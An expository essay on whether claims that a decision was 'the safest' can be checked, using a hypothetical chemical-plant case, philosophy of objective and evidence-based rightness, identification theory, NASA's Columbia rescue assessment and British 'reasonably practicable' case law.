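# When can a claim that a decision maximized safety be checked?

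## What the claim says and what would count as a check

People who make dangerous decisions often defend them afterwards by saying that the chosen action was the safest one available. Pilots, plant managers, regulators and company executives say this, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) now make similar claims. The claim compares something that happened with something that did not. Investigators, courts and auditors have to decide whether to believe it. How well they can check it depends on which records and comparisons exist and on exactly what the speaker meant by "safest".

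An invented case shows how much the word "safest" leaves open. The manager of a chemical plant learns that a cooling pump is vibrating more than it should, a month before the plant is due to stop for maintenance. The manager keeps the plant running until then, no accident follows, and the manager says afterwards that keeping it running was the safest choice.

To check the manager's claim, a listener has to fill in several terms that the manager left out. One is the option set, meaning the actions the manager could have taken, including keeping the plant running. Any action in the set that the manager did not take is a rejected option. The listener also needs a harm measure, which specifies what counts as harm, to whom, and over what period, and needs to know what information the estimates were based on. The last missing term is the branch point, the moment when the imagined alternative departs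 from what actually happened. Stopping the plant on Monday and stopping it on the Friday before are different alternatives, even if the manager would call both "stopping the plant".

Suppose the manager considered only two options, keeping the plant running or stopping it immediately, and counted serious injuries to staff within a month. Stopping and restarting a chemical plant is dangerous because crews work close to the equipment while temperatures and pressures change. Suppose also that, based on what the manager had read by Monday, a thousand such decisions would lead to 4 injuries if every manager kept the plant running and 6 if every manager stopped it. Keeping the plant running is then the safest option. The table changes one term at a time.

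| What changes | Injuries if running on | Injuries if stopping | Safest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | Running on |
| Half load joins the option set, with 3 injuries | 4 | 6 | Half load |
| The harm measure includes the plant's neighbours | 9 | 7 | Stopping |
| The period grows from a month to a year | 7 | 6 | Stopping |
| The information includes an oil test the manager had not read | 8 | 6 | Stopping |
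| The branch point moves back to Friday | 4 | 2 | Stopping |

All six rows describe ordinary circumstances involving the same pump, and five of them go against the manager. A leak from a failed pump would drift into the town. A month of vibration wears the shaft and causes trouble later in the year. The unread oil test found metal flakes, which double the estimated risk of keeping the pump running. The plant was idle on Friday for an unrelated reason, so a crew could have changed the pump then without an extra restart.

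The comparison also needs a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, points out that an action nobody performs has no consequences. If someone helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub, only the helping has consequences, so they are trivially both the best and the worst. By the same reasoning, the month the manager kept the plant running was both the safest and the most dangerous option, since it was the only one that took place. To say anything of interest, the manager has to say what would have happened if the plant had stopped. Despite the name, the if-clause of a counterfactual can be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. For example, a doctor who remarks that arsenic would have produced exactly the patient's present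 symptoms may be arguing that the patient took arsenic. In claims about safety, the if-clause is normally false because it describes a rejected option.

The if-clause is usually loose as well. Hájek asks exactly how the old lady's helper would have gone to the pub, if the helper had gone, and at which millisecond the helper would have walked in. "If the manager had stopped the plant" likewise covers both a slow two-day cooling and an emergency shutdown, with a rested crew or a tired one, and the injuries might differ between these cases. Philosophers dispute whether such loose sentences can be true at all. Either way, a speaker can reduce the problem by saying when the alternative departs from what happened and how it would have started, and by keeping the period short.

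Four similar claims are easy to mistake for the manager's. "Keeping the plant running was safe" describes one action and compares it with nothing. "It was safe enough" means that the risk fell below some threshold, which several options can meet. "Safer than before" compares two periods in the plant's past, both of which happened, so the comparison by itself involves no rejected option. "The decision was reasonable" is about the manager's grounds, which may include the cost of lost production as well as the risk of injury.

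All four claims take less evidence to support than "safest", but none of them implies it or follows from it. If the limit for "safe enough" is 2 injuries per thousand decisions, then running on, at 4, is the safer of the manager's two options but still not safe enough. A company that proves its plant had a better year than the last one has shown something useful, but it has not compared running on with stopping.

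### Safest in fact, on the evidence, or in the decider's opinion

Even with every term specified, "safest" can mean three things. An option is safest in fact if it would have led to the least harm, whatever anyone knew. It is safest on the evidence if it had the least expected harm given the information available at the time. It is safest in the decider's opinion if the decider believed it was the safest.

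Moral philosophers have argued over the same distinction in the meaning of "ought" since at least the 1930s. Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) describes three views. On the Objective View, people ought to do what is best. On the Subjective View, they ought to do what they believe is best. On the Prospective View, in its first rough form, they ought to do what is probably best. The three views can imply different choices in the same case. For example, Jill, a physician, can give her patient John one of three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her points to C.

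The readings can also differ when someone gets lucky. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, describes a driver who nears a familiar junction in the middle of the night and could speed through. Other cars are rare, but a crash at that speed would probably kill someone. If no car is coming, speeding through is perfectly safe in fact, but on the driver's evidence it is plainly more dangerous than stopping. Zimmerman discusses a cruder version, in which Jill throws a cloth over the drugs, reaches underneath and happens to pull out the best one. Few people would call that choice reasonable.

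In both of those cases, better information would have made the readings agree. The philosopher Frank Jackson, in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), gives an example in which the decider knows in advance that the readings will disagree. Jill again has three drugs. Drug A is very likely to relieve John's complaint without fully curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which.

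Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, puts numbers on a version of this case. A complete cure is worth +100, death −100, the imperfect cure a certain +75, and leaving John untreated −50. To restate these as harm, measure how far each outcome falls short of the complete cure. The complete cure then scores 0, the imperfect cure 25, no treatment 150 and death 200. The expected harm of an option is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up:

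- Drug A: 1 × 25 = 25
- Drug B: ½ × 0 + ½ × 200 = 100
- Drug C: ½ × 200 + ½ × 0 = 100
- No treatment: 1 × 150 = 150

Drug A is the safest on the evidence by a wide margin. Jill knows when writing the prescription that A is not the safest in fact, because one of B and C would do no harm. On these values, Jill should switch to B only if the chance that B kills is below 25 in 200, so Jill must be more than 87.5 per cent sure that B is the cure.

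The example also shows why "safest on the evidence" should mean "lowest expected harm" rather than "most likely to be the safest in fact". Expected harm takes account of how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Under the other definition, drug A and no treatment would tie for last, each with a probability of zero, and Jill would have to choose at random between B and C. Zimmerman's first wording of the Prospective View has this flaw, which is presumably one reason Zimmerman calls the wording rough.

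Mason, who favours the evidence-based reading for moral rightness, thinks the example alone does not prove that reading correct, and reports that Feldman considered a case with the same structure and still held that the right act is the one that would actually turn out best. Zimmerman rejects the reply that everybody is right in their own sense. He has a conscientious Jill answer "You're prevaricating" when she is told that she ought objectively to give one drug, subjectively another and prospectively a third, because she has learned nothing about what to do.

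Jill is still choosing, but people who look back on a decision have more than one legitimate interest in it, as Mason also observes. A doctor who has since learned which drug was the cure, and wants to do better next time, may say that it would have been right to prescribe that drug. The patient, who wants doctors to be rational, may say that the doctor was right to prescribe the safe one. Someone checking a claim about safety can use any of the three readings, since each is true or false. But the readings require different evidence, so the speaker has to say which one they mean.

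A claim that a decision was safest "on the evidence" must also specify whose evidence. Mason distinguishes beliefs about the situation, probabilities and values, and for each of them one can use what the decider actually had or what a reasonable person in that position would have had. Mason chooses the reasonable person. By that standard, if a reasonable manager would have opened the plant's maintenance log, the oil test counts as available information and stopping was the safest option on the evidence. If the laboratory had filed the result where no manager would look, keeping the plant running was the safest option.

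The evidence-based reading is also more demanding than the simple arithmetic suggests. Feldman complains that a real Jill would have far more than four options. A website listed at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and with doses and combinations the alternatives run to well over a million, each with thousands of possible outcomes. No doctor can write down an expected value for every one. Feldman is objecting to the idea that expected value gives people a usable procedure for deciding, but the objection applies equally to anyone who says afterwards that an action was the safest of all those available, since nobody calculated the expected values of them all. A speaker who claims only to have chosen the safest of three or four named options has made a smaller claim that someone could investigate. What counts as an option is also disputed. Mullen (2018) argues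 that a person's options are typically only the decisions they are certain they can make.

If keeping the plant running led to no injuries, it was safest "in fact" in the weak sense that no rejected option could have led to fewer. The same is true of the driver's decision to speed through the empty junction. It may also be true of every rejected option, if stopping the plant would have led to no injuries either. The manager surely means something stronger, that stopping would have hurt someone, and the uneventful month is no evidence of that.

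A speaker can change what the claim means when challenged. Suppose an inspector asks how running a plant on a shaking pump could have been safest. The manager replies that nobody got hurt, which is a point about the facts. The inspector says that perhaps nobody would have been hurt if the plant had stopped, either. The manager then says that a restart looked riskier on Monday's information. When the inspector produces the oil test, the manager says that continuing to run honestly seemed safest at the time.

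All of these answers may be true, and the manager may be giving them honestly. But they defend three different claims, and the manager dropped each one when the inspector found evidence against it. If the pump had failed and injured someone, the manager could have started with the second answer. Almost anything the inspector could find is consistent with some reading of "it was the safest choice", so the inspector can't test the claim until the manager commits to one reading.

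### When an observation is a check

Once the speaker has defined the terms and specified how to read the claim, a check on the claim C is an observation E that is more likely if C is true than if it is false, so that P(E | C) > P(E | not C). The ratio of these probabilities measures the strength of the check, and an observation with a ratio close to 1 is hardly worth making.

On the evidence-based reading, the manager claims that running on risks 4 injuries per thousand decisions, against 6 for stopping. The rival figure for running on, which includes the oil test, is 8 per thousand. If each accident counts as one injury, a month without an accident had a probability of 99.6 per cent on the manager's figure and 99.2 per cent on the rival figure. The ratio is about 1.004, so the accident-free month, which is the only evidence the manager offers, favours the manager's figure by less than half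 a per cent.

An inspection would be a much better check. Suppose a crew opening the pump at the planned stop would find a cracked bearing 5 per cent of the time if the manager's figure is right and 60 per cent of the time if the rival figure is right. A crack is then twelve times as likely under the rival figure, and a sound bearing is about 2.4 times as likely under the manager's (95 divided by 40). The inspection could therefore support either figure, but a crack would be stronger evidence against the manager's figure than a sound bearing would be for it.

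If an observation is more likely when a claim is true, its absence must be more likely when the claim is false, so a check can go either way. Someone who would take a sound bearing as support for the claim but explain away a cracked one is therefore not using the inspection as a check. The two possible results can still differ greatly in weight, so it helps to ask separately whether a claim is confirmable and whether it is refutable. A claim is confirmable if someone could obtain an observation that counts strongly for it, and refutable if someone could obtain one that counts strongly against it.

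"Safest" means at least as safe as every rejected option, so one safer option refutes the claim, while confirming it requires a comparison with all of them. An inspector can therefore refute it by establishing that half load would have been safer. To confirm it, a manager who has shown that stopping would have been worse still has to compare the decision with half load and any other option in the set.

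The words "if it were false" are a weak spot in the definition, because a claim can be false in many ways and the probability of an observation depends on which one the checker assumes. The statistician Richard Royall discussed a version of this problem, and *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on the Error Statistics site, raises it as an objection.

Suppose someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. The probability of that card was 1 in 52 if the deck is normal, and 1 if it is a trick deck made of 52 aces of diamonds. The draw therefore supports the trick deck over the normal deck by a factor of 52. The same would happen with any other card, since one can always imagine a deck made entirely of the card just drawn.

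Royall did not find this disturbing. The post describes Royall's answer as an appeal to the prior belief that a trick deck was unlikely, which nearly everyone held. With safety claims, a manager who waits for the result and then describes the avoided danger to fit it will always seem to have good support, and so will a critic who invents the negligence after an accident. The comparison means something only if both sides state the claim and its rival before they see the result, or at least don't tailor them to it.

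Side assumptions leave a similar gap. The figures of 5 and 60 per cent for the cracked bearing rest on beliefs about how bearings wear, and a manager who finds a crack could defend the claim by changing those beliefs. The philosopher Elliott Sober has proposed a criterion of testability that, like the definition used here, compares a claim with a rival. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, objects that Sober's limits on side assumptions are too weak. A partial remedy is to allow only assumptions that somebody can test on other pumps, without reference to this decision.

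Checks also differ in whether anyone can still carry them out. A claim is checkable in principle if some possible observation would bear on it, and checkable in practice if somebody can make that observation with the records, equipment and money at hand. The manager's claim is checkable in principle because someone could examine the bearing. That remains true if a contractor melts the pump down for scrap a week after the planned stop, but the inspector can then no longer carry out the best check. The three readings need different evidence, which can be missing for different reasons. To check the decider's opinion, the inspector needs notes or messages from the time. The evidence-based reading requires whatever information had reached the plant by Monday. The reading "in fact" requires the outcome of stopping, which nobody recorded because it never occurred.

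Some questions cannot be settled however many records survive. Statisticians and economists call the study of this limit identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would settle it, under stated assumptions. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949, wanted to distinguish this limit from the ordinary uncertainty of small samples, which more data can reduce. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives a definition broad enough to cover most uses. It has three parts: the set of worlds possible under the assumptions, a rule that gives the data each world would produce, and a rule that gives the answer to the question in each world. The observed data rule out every world that would have produced different data. If the answer is the same in all the remaining worlds, the data identify it. If it differs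 between any two of them, no analysis of those data can determine which answer is right.

Suppose 1,000 plants have each had a vibrating pump. At 600 of them the managers kept the pump running, and 6 of those pumps failed. At the other 400 the managers stopped the pump. We can't tell from the records how many of those 400 would have failed if they had been kept running. All of them may have been sound, or the managers may have stopped them because all were about to burst. So if all 1,000 pumps had been kept running, between 6 and 406 would have failed, or 0.6 to 40.6 per cent. Records from a million more plants, in the same proportions, would not narrow that percentage range.

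Basse and Bojinov use the term "identification region" for the set of answers that fit both the data and the assumptions. Adding assumptions can shrink this region. If engineers can defend the assumption that the pumps at the stopped plants were at most five times as likely to fail as the others, at most 20 of the 400 would have failed, and the region narrows to between 0.6 and 2.6 per cent. If all the managers had decided by tossing a coin, then with enough plants the two groups of pumps would be alike, the failure rate would be 1 per cent in both, and the region would shrink to that single number. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption, so anyone who doubts the assumption has no reason to accept the narrower result.

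Basse and Bojinov also distinguish a quantity that the data at hand identify from one that any possible data would identify, and the manager's claim falls between the two. The weak reading of the claim is that no rejected option would have led to fewer injuries. An injury count of zero settles this reading, because no count can be lower. Even one injury leaves it open, because stopping might have hurt nobody. The strong reading is that stopping would have hurt someone, and it stays open even after a month without injuries. The plant's records from that month, however detailed, fit both a world in which a worker is burned during the restart and one in which the restart goes smoothly. To choose between those worlds, an inspector needs information from outside that month, such as a model of how the plant behaves during a restart or the records of similar plants that did stop.

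## Which other options were available

A critic can refute the claim that a decision maximized safety by finding one safer option that was available, without showing that it was the best alternative or identifying the others. A defender has to compare the chosen option with every other available one, so showing that twenty were less safe is not enough if a twenty-first has not been checked.

Even when the list of alternatives is complete, each one must be shown to be no safer than the option chosen. Suppose the plant manager lists ten alternatives to keeping the plant running and is 95 per cent sure, for each one, that it was no safer. If the ten judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With twenty alternatives, it falls to about 36 per cent.

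One argument can sometimes rule out many options at once. Every plan for stopping the plant ends in a restart, so if the restart alone is riskier than running the plant for another month, the manager can reject all of these plans, fast or slow, without comparing them. Investigators of an AI agent may also be able to search for better options by rerunning the agent from a saved state, which is impossible with a chemical plant.

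A defender can reply that a safer option wasn't available, so disputes about "safest" often turn into disputes about "available". Suppose the inspector points out that half load would have led to 3 injuries per thousand decisions instead of 4. The manager might answer that the pump cannot turn that slowly, that nobody at the plant knew it could, that the lost production would have bankrupted the company, or that the operating licence forbids it. An engineer could test the first answer on a similar pump. Checking the others would require finding out what the staff had read and examining the company's accounts and the text of the licence.

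Only the first answer implies that the plant could not have run at half load. The other three give reasons the manager did not take a safer course that was physically possible. These may be good reasons, but each one removes options from the list, and the claim to have chosen the safest option gets weaker as the list gets shorter. Lack of time can also rule out options. After an airline crew ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, for example, investigators had to ask how many seconds the pilots needed to understand their situation before they could turn for a runway.

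A claim that an option was unknown needs especially careful checking, because people can keep an option unknown by not looking for it. This happened on the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia.

### Could anyone have saved Columbia's crew?

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers saw the strike on film the next day. NASA staff made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which military satellites or telescopes might have supplied, but managers never obtained any. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and Columbia broke apart over Texas, killing all seven astronauts.

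Some managers had thought that pictures would make no difference. Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification* reproduces a transcript from 21 January in which Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, dismisses the foam as a concern for the current mission "because there is not much we can do about it". Spaceflight Now's *Columbia rescue mission feasible, but unlikely* (2003) quotes the two reasons shuttle programme manager Ronald Dittemore gave on the day of the accident for not seeking pictures: earlier ones had not been very useful, and "there was zero that we could do about it". According to MPR News' *If space shuttle is doomed, do you tell the crew?* (2013), the former flight director Wayne Hale recalled ten years later that Jon Harpold, then head of mission operations, had said that if the heat shield was damaged, "it's probably better not to know".

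"Nothing could have been done" means that no option would have saved anyone. Soon after the accident, the aviation magazine FlightGlobal gave several reasons for this claim. The crew had no way to repair heat-shield tiles and no equipment for a spacewalk outside the cargo bay. Columbia lacked the fuel to reach the International Space Station, and Dittemore said that a gentler re-entry was impossible. Even if all these points had been correct, they would not have proved the claim, because none of them concerns rescue by a second shuttle.

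The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which the US government set up to explain the disaster, heard several NASA officials repeat the claim and ordered NASA to test it. The Board told NASA's engineers to assume that managers had recognized the damage early in the flight and quickly decided to attempt a repair or a rescue, "with no regard to risk". NASA reported the results in its *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003) (STS-107 was the flight's official number).

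The engineers began by working out how long the crew could have stayed alive in orbit. Lithium hydroxide, which absorbs the carbon dioxide people breathe out, would have run out first. Columbia carried 69 cans of it. If the astronauts had stopped exercising and doing experiments and had slept 12 hours a day, the cans would have kept carbon dioxide within the normal limit, about 2 per cent of the cabin air, for 30 days. With only 8 hours of sleep a day, the cans could still have lasted 30 days, but carbon dioxide would have risen to over 3 per cent. Flight surgeons expected headaches and shortness of breath at that level but no lasting harm. Thirty days after launch was the morning of 15 February 2003, two weeks after Columbia broke apart. Oxygen, the next supply to run out, would have lasted about a day longer.

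The next task was to see what anyone could have done in that time.

| Option | What NASA's engineers concluded |
|---|---|
| Fly to the space station | Impossible: it required a change in velocity of about 12,600 feet per second, and Columbia had propellant for 448 |
| Send supplies on a Russian Soyuz rocket | Impossible: the launch site is too far north to reach Columbia's orbit |
| Send supplies on an Ariane 4 rocket from French Guiana | Very difficult to prepare in three weeks, but still under study |
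| Restore the used absorbent by exposing it to heat and vacuum | Unknown: tests were still going on |
| Patch the wing in orbit | Unlikely to work |
| Fetch the crew with the shuttle Atlantis | The best option, if several assumptions held |

In the first row, one argument rules out many options. No choice of route or timing could have made up a shortfall of 12,000 feet per second, so nobody had to examine each possible flight path to the station. The third and fourth rows were still unresolved when the engineers handed in their work in May 2003. This hardly mattered because they had found an option that might have saved the crew, but it would have mattered a great deal if they had been trying to prove that nothing could have.

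To repair a six-inch hole in the front edge of the wing with whatever was on board, a spacewalking astronaut would have pushed in a bag of metal tools and scraps, added bags of water and covered the opening with insulation. The water would have frozen after three to six days in shadow. The engineers hoped the ice and metal would delay the burning of the wing's main support long enough for the crew to parachute out at about 34,000 feet. They could not calculate whether the patch would last that long, and their limited heat analysis was not encouraging.

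Atlantis was a better prospect because NASA was already preparing it for a launch on 1 March. In the engineers' hypothetical timeline, managers learn of the foam strike on 17 January and request pictures on the 18th, but the pictures are inconclusive. On the 20th two astronauts go out to inspect the wing. One holds on to the cargo bay door and stretches across to the wing, with towels taped to one boot to avoid damaging it, while the other climbs down the first astronaut's body to see the underside. The engineers judged that this inspection would have carried little risk of injury and would probably have given a clear answer. Ground crews then start working on Atlantis around the clock.

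On that schedule Atlantis could have taken off on 10, 11 or 12 February, Greenwich time. If it had launched on the 12th, it would have met Columbia on the 13th, when Columbia still had about 36 hours of absorbent left. Two pilots would have held the shuttles close together for eight or nine hours while two spacewalkers brought the crew across, mostly in pairs. Atlantis would have landed with eleven people, and controllers would have dropped the empty Columbia into the Pacific. To meet a rendezvous window, the launch site would have had to start work by 22 January, the day after Ham told colleagues there was not much they could do.

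All of this rests on assumptions, some of which the Board had imposed:

- Managers recognize the danger within days, and the damage is unmistakable. The engineers assumed a visible hole or a missing seal and excluded a crack or a bent panel, which an astronaut might not have spotted. Nobody knows exactly what the real damage looked like.
- Nothing goes wrong while crews prepare Atlantis. They would have had 11 days at the launch pad, where the previous record was 14, and would have skipped several tests and rehearsals. NASA rated each omission as low risk or no risk, but a leak discovered during the countdown would have left no time for repairs.
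- NASA is willing to expose a second crew to the same danger. Foam had broken off the same part of the tank on at least two of the last three flights, and Atlantis would have flown with an unmodified tank.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) called the rescue "challenging but feasible". NASA's engineers rated most of the separate steps as low or moderate risk, but said that rushing all of them together was riskier than those ratings indicated.

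This refutes the claim that nothing could have been done, if "could" means what was physically and technically possible, but it does not show that a rescue would have worked. Harold Gehman, who chaired the Board, listed six conditions that all had to hold, such as good weather and a countdown without mechanical trouble, and called a rescue conceivable but "not even highly likely". If, for illustration, each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all six would hold only about 26 per cent of the time.

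An option that would probably fail can still be the safest on the evidence. If managers had known that Columbia was doomed, they would have expected all seven of its crew to die without a rescue attempt. An attempt with a 26 per cent chance of success would save 1.83 lives on average and put four more people at risk, so it would reduce expected deaths unless Atlantis's crew had more than about a 46 per cent chance of dying. But if the inspection had left only a 10 per cent chance that Columbia was doomed, the attempt would save 0.18 lives on average, and it would reduce expected deaths only if the risk to Atlantis's crew was below 5 per cent. Gehman made the same point without numbers, saying that NASA would have been more likely to launch if there was a great big hole in the wing, but that with a tiny one the decision would have been "very hard to come by".

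The main objection to the study is that the rescue was feasible only in theory. Spaceflight Now judged that it had almost no chance of happening, because managers had no proof of a hole and NASA was extremely unlikely to launch another shuttle into the same danger. Gehman agreed that the study assumed conditions "which were not present in January of 2003".

The objection is right about what NASA would have done, but it is a poor defence of the claim that nothing could have been done. Managers lacked proof of a hole partly because they had not asked for pictures, and they had not asked partly because they believed they could do nothing about a hole. Their lack of proof therefore can't show that this belief was correct. NASA's reluctance to launch Atlantis was its own choice, so it isn't a reason to call that option unavailable. If it were, every rejected option would be unavailable and every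 decision would be the safest. For a manager lower down, however, a superior's likely refusal is a real constraint, so which options were available depends on whose decision is being examined.

Which options were available also depends on which decision is being judged. On Mullen's view that people's options are only the decisions they are certain they can make, a successful rescue was never an option for anyone at NASA, but asking for pictures was. The Board was mainly interested in that earlier decision. Gehman explained that if nothing could have saved the crew, the handling of the requests for pictures was merely bureaucratic fumbling, but if something could have, it was closer to a life-and-death decision. The study removed one of Dittemore's two reasons for not seeking pictures. It did not test the other, that the pictures would be inconclusive, because the engineers assumed this and,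 in their scenario, sent astronauts out to look.

### When the accused has to prove that nothing more was practicable

The Board also criticized managers for making the engineers who wanted pictures prove that the situation was unsafe, when NASA normally required people to prove that a situation was safe. The engineers needed the pictures to prove this. When evidence is missing, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

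Many duties in British safety law require an employer to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". When prosecutors accuse someone of failing in such a duty, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 puts the burden of proof on the accused, who must show that doing "more than was in fact done" was not reasonably practicable. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants "will already have considered" which means were practicable, because the duty itself requires it (Hansard, 18 February 1975).

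The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the Act. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr, explains that an owner who failed to do so was liable unless they could prove that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable. In the 1949 case itself, Lord Justice Asquith said that this was a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and show "a gross disproportion between them" to escape liability. A measure is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice seems only somewhat greater than the risk justifies.

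Engineers have turned this test into arithmetic. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British pipeline operators, works through some cases with fictional figures (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). In one of them, a rural stretch of gas pipeline has an expected 0.000431 casualties a year, or about one in 2,300 years. The operator could cover 300 metres of the pipe with protective slabs. This would cost £375,000, or £9,375 a year over an assumed life of 40 years, and would reduce the expected casualties to 0.0000612 a year. The calculation has three steps:

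- Casualties prevented per year: 0.000431 − 0.0000612 ≈ 0.00037
- Cost of preventing one casualty: £9,375 ÷ 0.00037 ≈ £25.3 million
- Ratio to the value placed on preventing a death: £25.3 million ÷ £2.5 million ≈ 10.1

The guide recommends treating a cost as grossly disproportionate when the ratio exceeds 10. The slabs are therefore a borderline case, and the guide advises the operator to check the assumptions again. This is sensible because assuming a life of 41 years instead of 40 would lower the ratio to 9.9 and make the slabs compulsory. The limit of 10 is only a recommendation, and UKOPA says there is no authoritative guidance on when a disproportion is gross.

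The operator could also replace the 300 metres with thicker pipe for £1 million. This is the safest option in the example and would reduce the expected casualties further, to 0.0000296 a year. But the ratio would be 24.9, and the guide calls this cost unjustifiable, so the operator does not have to install the thicker pipe.

Courts have also applied the burden in cases where such exact calculation was impossible. Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing JCB digger crushed one of the firm's self-employed subcontractors to death. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had not been reasonably practicable to do more to make the reversing safe. The jury convicted, and in 2002 the Court of Appeal upheld the judge's direction on the burden. According to the extract in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, the prosecution must first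 prove that the defendant owed a duty and that the safety standard was breached. The defendant then has to show that nothing more was reasonably practicable, and may do so in any way.

The judges in *Davies* admitted that someone could be convicted under this rule despite reasonable doubt about their guilt. They accepted it partly because the defendant would know the relevant facts and, in complicated cases, might be the only one with the relevant expertise. They also worried that if prosecutors had to disprove the defence, trials would be about what the authorities thought the defendant should have done, instead of what the defendant did or ought to have done.

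In *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a nursing home company brought another challenge to the rule in the Court of Appeal. A resident had died after scalding water entered her bath, and the prosecution said that suitable, regularly serviced temperature-control valves would have prevented her death. The company's lawyer argued that the burden undermined the presumption of innocence. A director who was also being prosecuted pointed out that the offence could now lead to prison, unlike at the time of *Davies*. The court refused permission to appeal because the House of Lords had approved *Davies* after Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to two years. The ruling came before the trial and decided only which side had to prove what.

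Under section 40, the accused must prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. This resembles a claim to have chosen the safest available option, because both are about every further measure anyone might think of. A court can always reach a verdict, because the accused loses if the evidence is inconclusive. An inspector checking an ordinary safety claim has no such rule, and may have to report that nobody can tell whether it is true.

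The test also limits the argument over what was available. A defendant can't dismiss a measure as too expensive unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. The court asks only whether the defendant should have done more, so it doesn't have to rank every possible measure. The list of measures is usually short. The defence in *AH Ltd* pointed out that prosecutors inevitably say which further steps the defendant should have taken, and that expert witnesses for both sides then argue about them. The experts argue about whether a step was worth taking given the risk, so the defendant doesn't have to prove what would have happened if someone had taken it.

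The legal test is easier to decide partly because it requires less than "safest". The operator who lays slabs and leaves the old pipe in place may well satisfy the law, even though thick pipe would have cut the remaining risk by about half. That operator can tell a court that nothing more was reasonably practicable, but the slabs were the safest option available only if "available" excludes options that cost too much.

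## Whether the outcome of a rejected option can be known

Two people can agree on every option that was available and still disagree about what each one would have led to. A sceptic would tell them that no evidence can settle the matter, and would argue as follows:

1. The claim that a decision was the safest is about what the rejected options would have led to.
2. Nobody ever observes what a rejected option would have led to.
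3. People can check a claim only by observing the outcomes it is about.
4. So nobody can check the claim that a decision was the safest.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but premise 1 is fully true only of claims about which option was safest in fact. A claim about which option the decider thought safest is about a belief, and a claim about which was safest on the evidence compares risks. For example, the plant manager's figure for stopping is about how often restarts injure people, and restarts at other plants provide evidence of that. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest when "safest" means "safest in fact".

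### Two potential outcomes, one of them missing

The best-known version of premise 2 comes from the statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Holland used a model he credited to Donald Rubin. The model starts with a unit, such as a person, a machine or a plot of land, and two treatments the unit could receive. Each unit has two potential outcomes, one for each treatment, and the effect of one treatment relative to the other is the difference between those outcomes.

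In the manager's case, the unit is this plant in this month, and the potential outcomes are two injury counts, Y(run) and Y(stop). Keeping the plant running was in fact safer than stopping it if Y(run) is smaller than Y(stop). The plant's records show that Y(run) was 0 but have no entry for Y(stop).

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". He emphasized the word "observe" because people may still have good reason to believe they know the missing value. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on will usually feel sure that it would otherwise have stayed dark. They are assuming that lamps stay off until switched on, and they would be less sure if this one had been flickering all evening.

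Holland described two ways around the problem. One, which he called the scientific solution, is to assume that a unit behaves the same way each time and try both treatments on it in turn. This works only if the timing makes no difference and the first trial doesn't affect the second. An engineer could run a pump in good condition at half speed in the morning and full speed in the afternoon, but a pump with a cracked bearing might be worse by the afternoon. If the first treatment kills someone, the second can't be tried on them.

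The statistical solution uses many units. The average difference between two potential outcomes equals the difference between their averages, so researchers can estimate each average from a different group of units. If they assign treatments at random, they can estimate the average effect, with some sampling error, but not the effect on any particular unit. Holland warned that both solutions rest on untestable assumptions.

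### Can other observations stand in for the missing one?

In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2000) argued that we can never observe counterfactual quantities or test the assumptions we make about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. For future decisions, Dawid recommended doing without counterfactuals. A decision-maker can estimate how likely each outcome is under each option and choose the option with the best prospects.

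In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2000) replied that ordinary scientific laws apply to cases nobody has observed. Ohm's law implies that the voltage across a resistor rises in proportion to the current. An engineer who measures 10 volts at 2 amps can therefore say that the voltage would have been 15 volts at 3 amps. Nobody can pass both currents through the resistor at the same moment, but the engineer can test the law by changing the current later.

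This is a good reason to reject premise 3. If people could check a claim only by observing the outcomes it describes, they could not check what Ohm's law implies about a current that nobody used. Likewise, a cracked bearing in the manager's pump is evidence about how dangerous it was to keep the plant running, even though it is not an injury.

Pearl also objected that some assumptions about counterfactuals have testable consequences. One such assumption is monotonicity, which holds that a treatment never harms anyone. Researchers can sometimes refute it by comparing the results of a trial with what happens when people choose for themselves whether to take the treatment.

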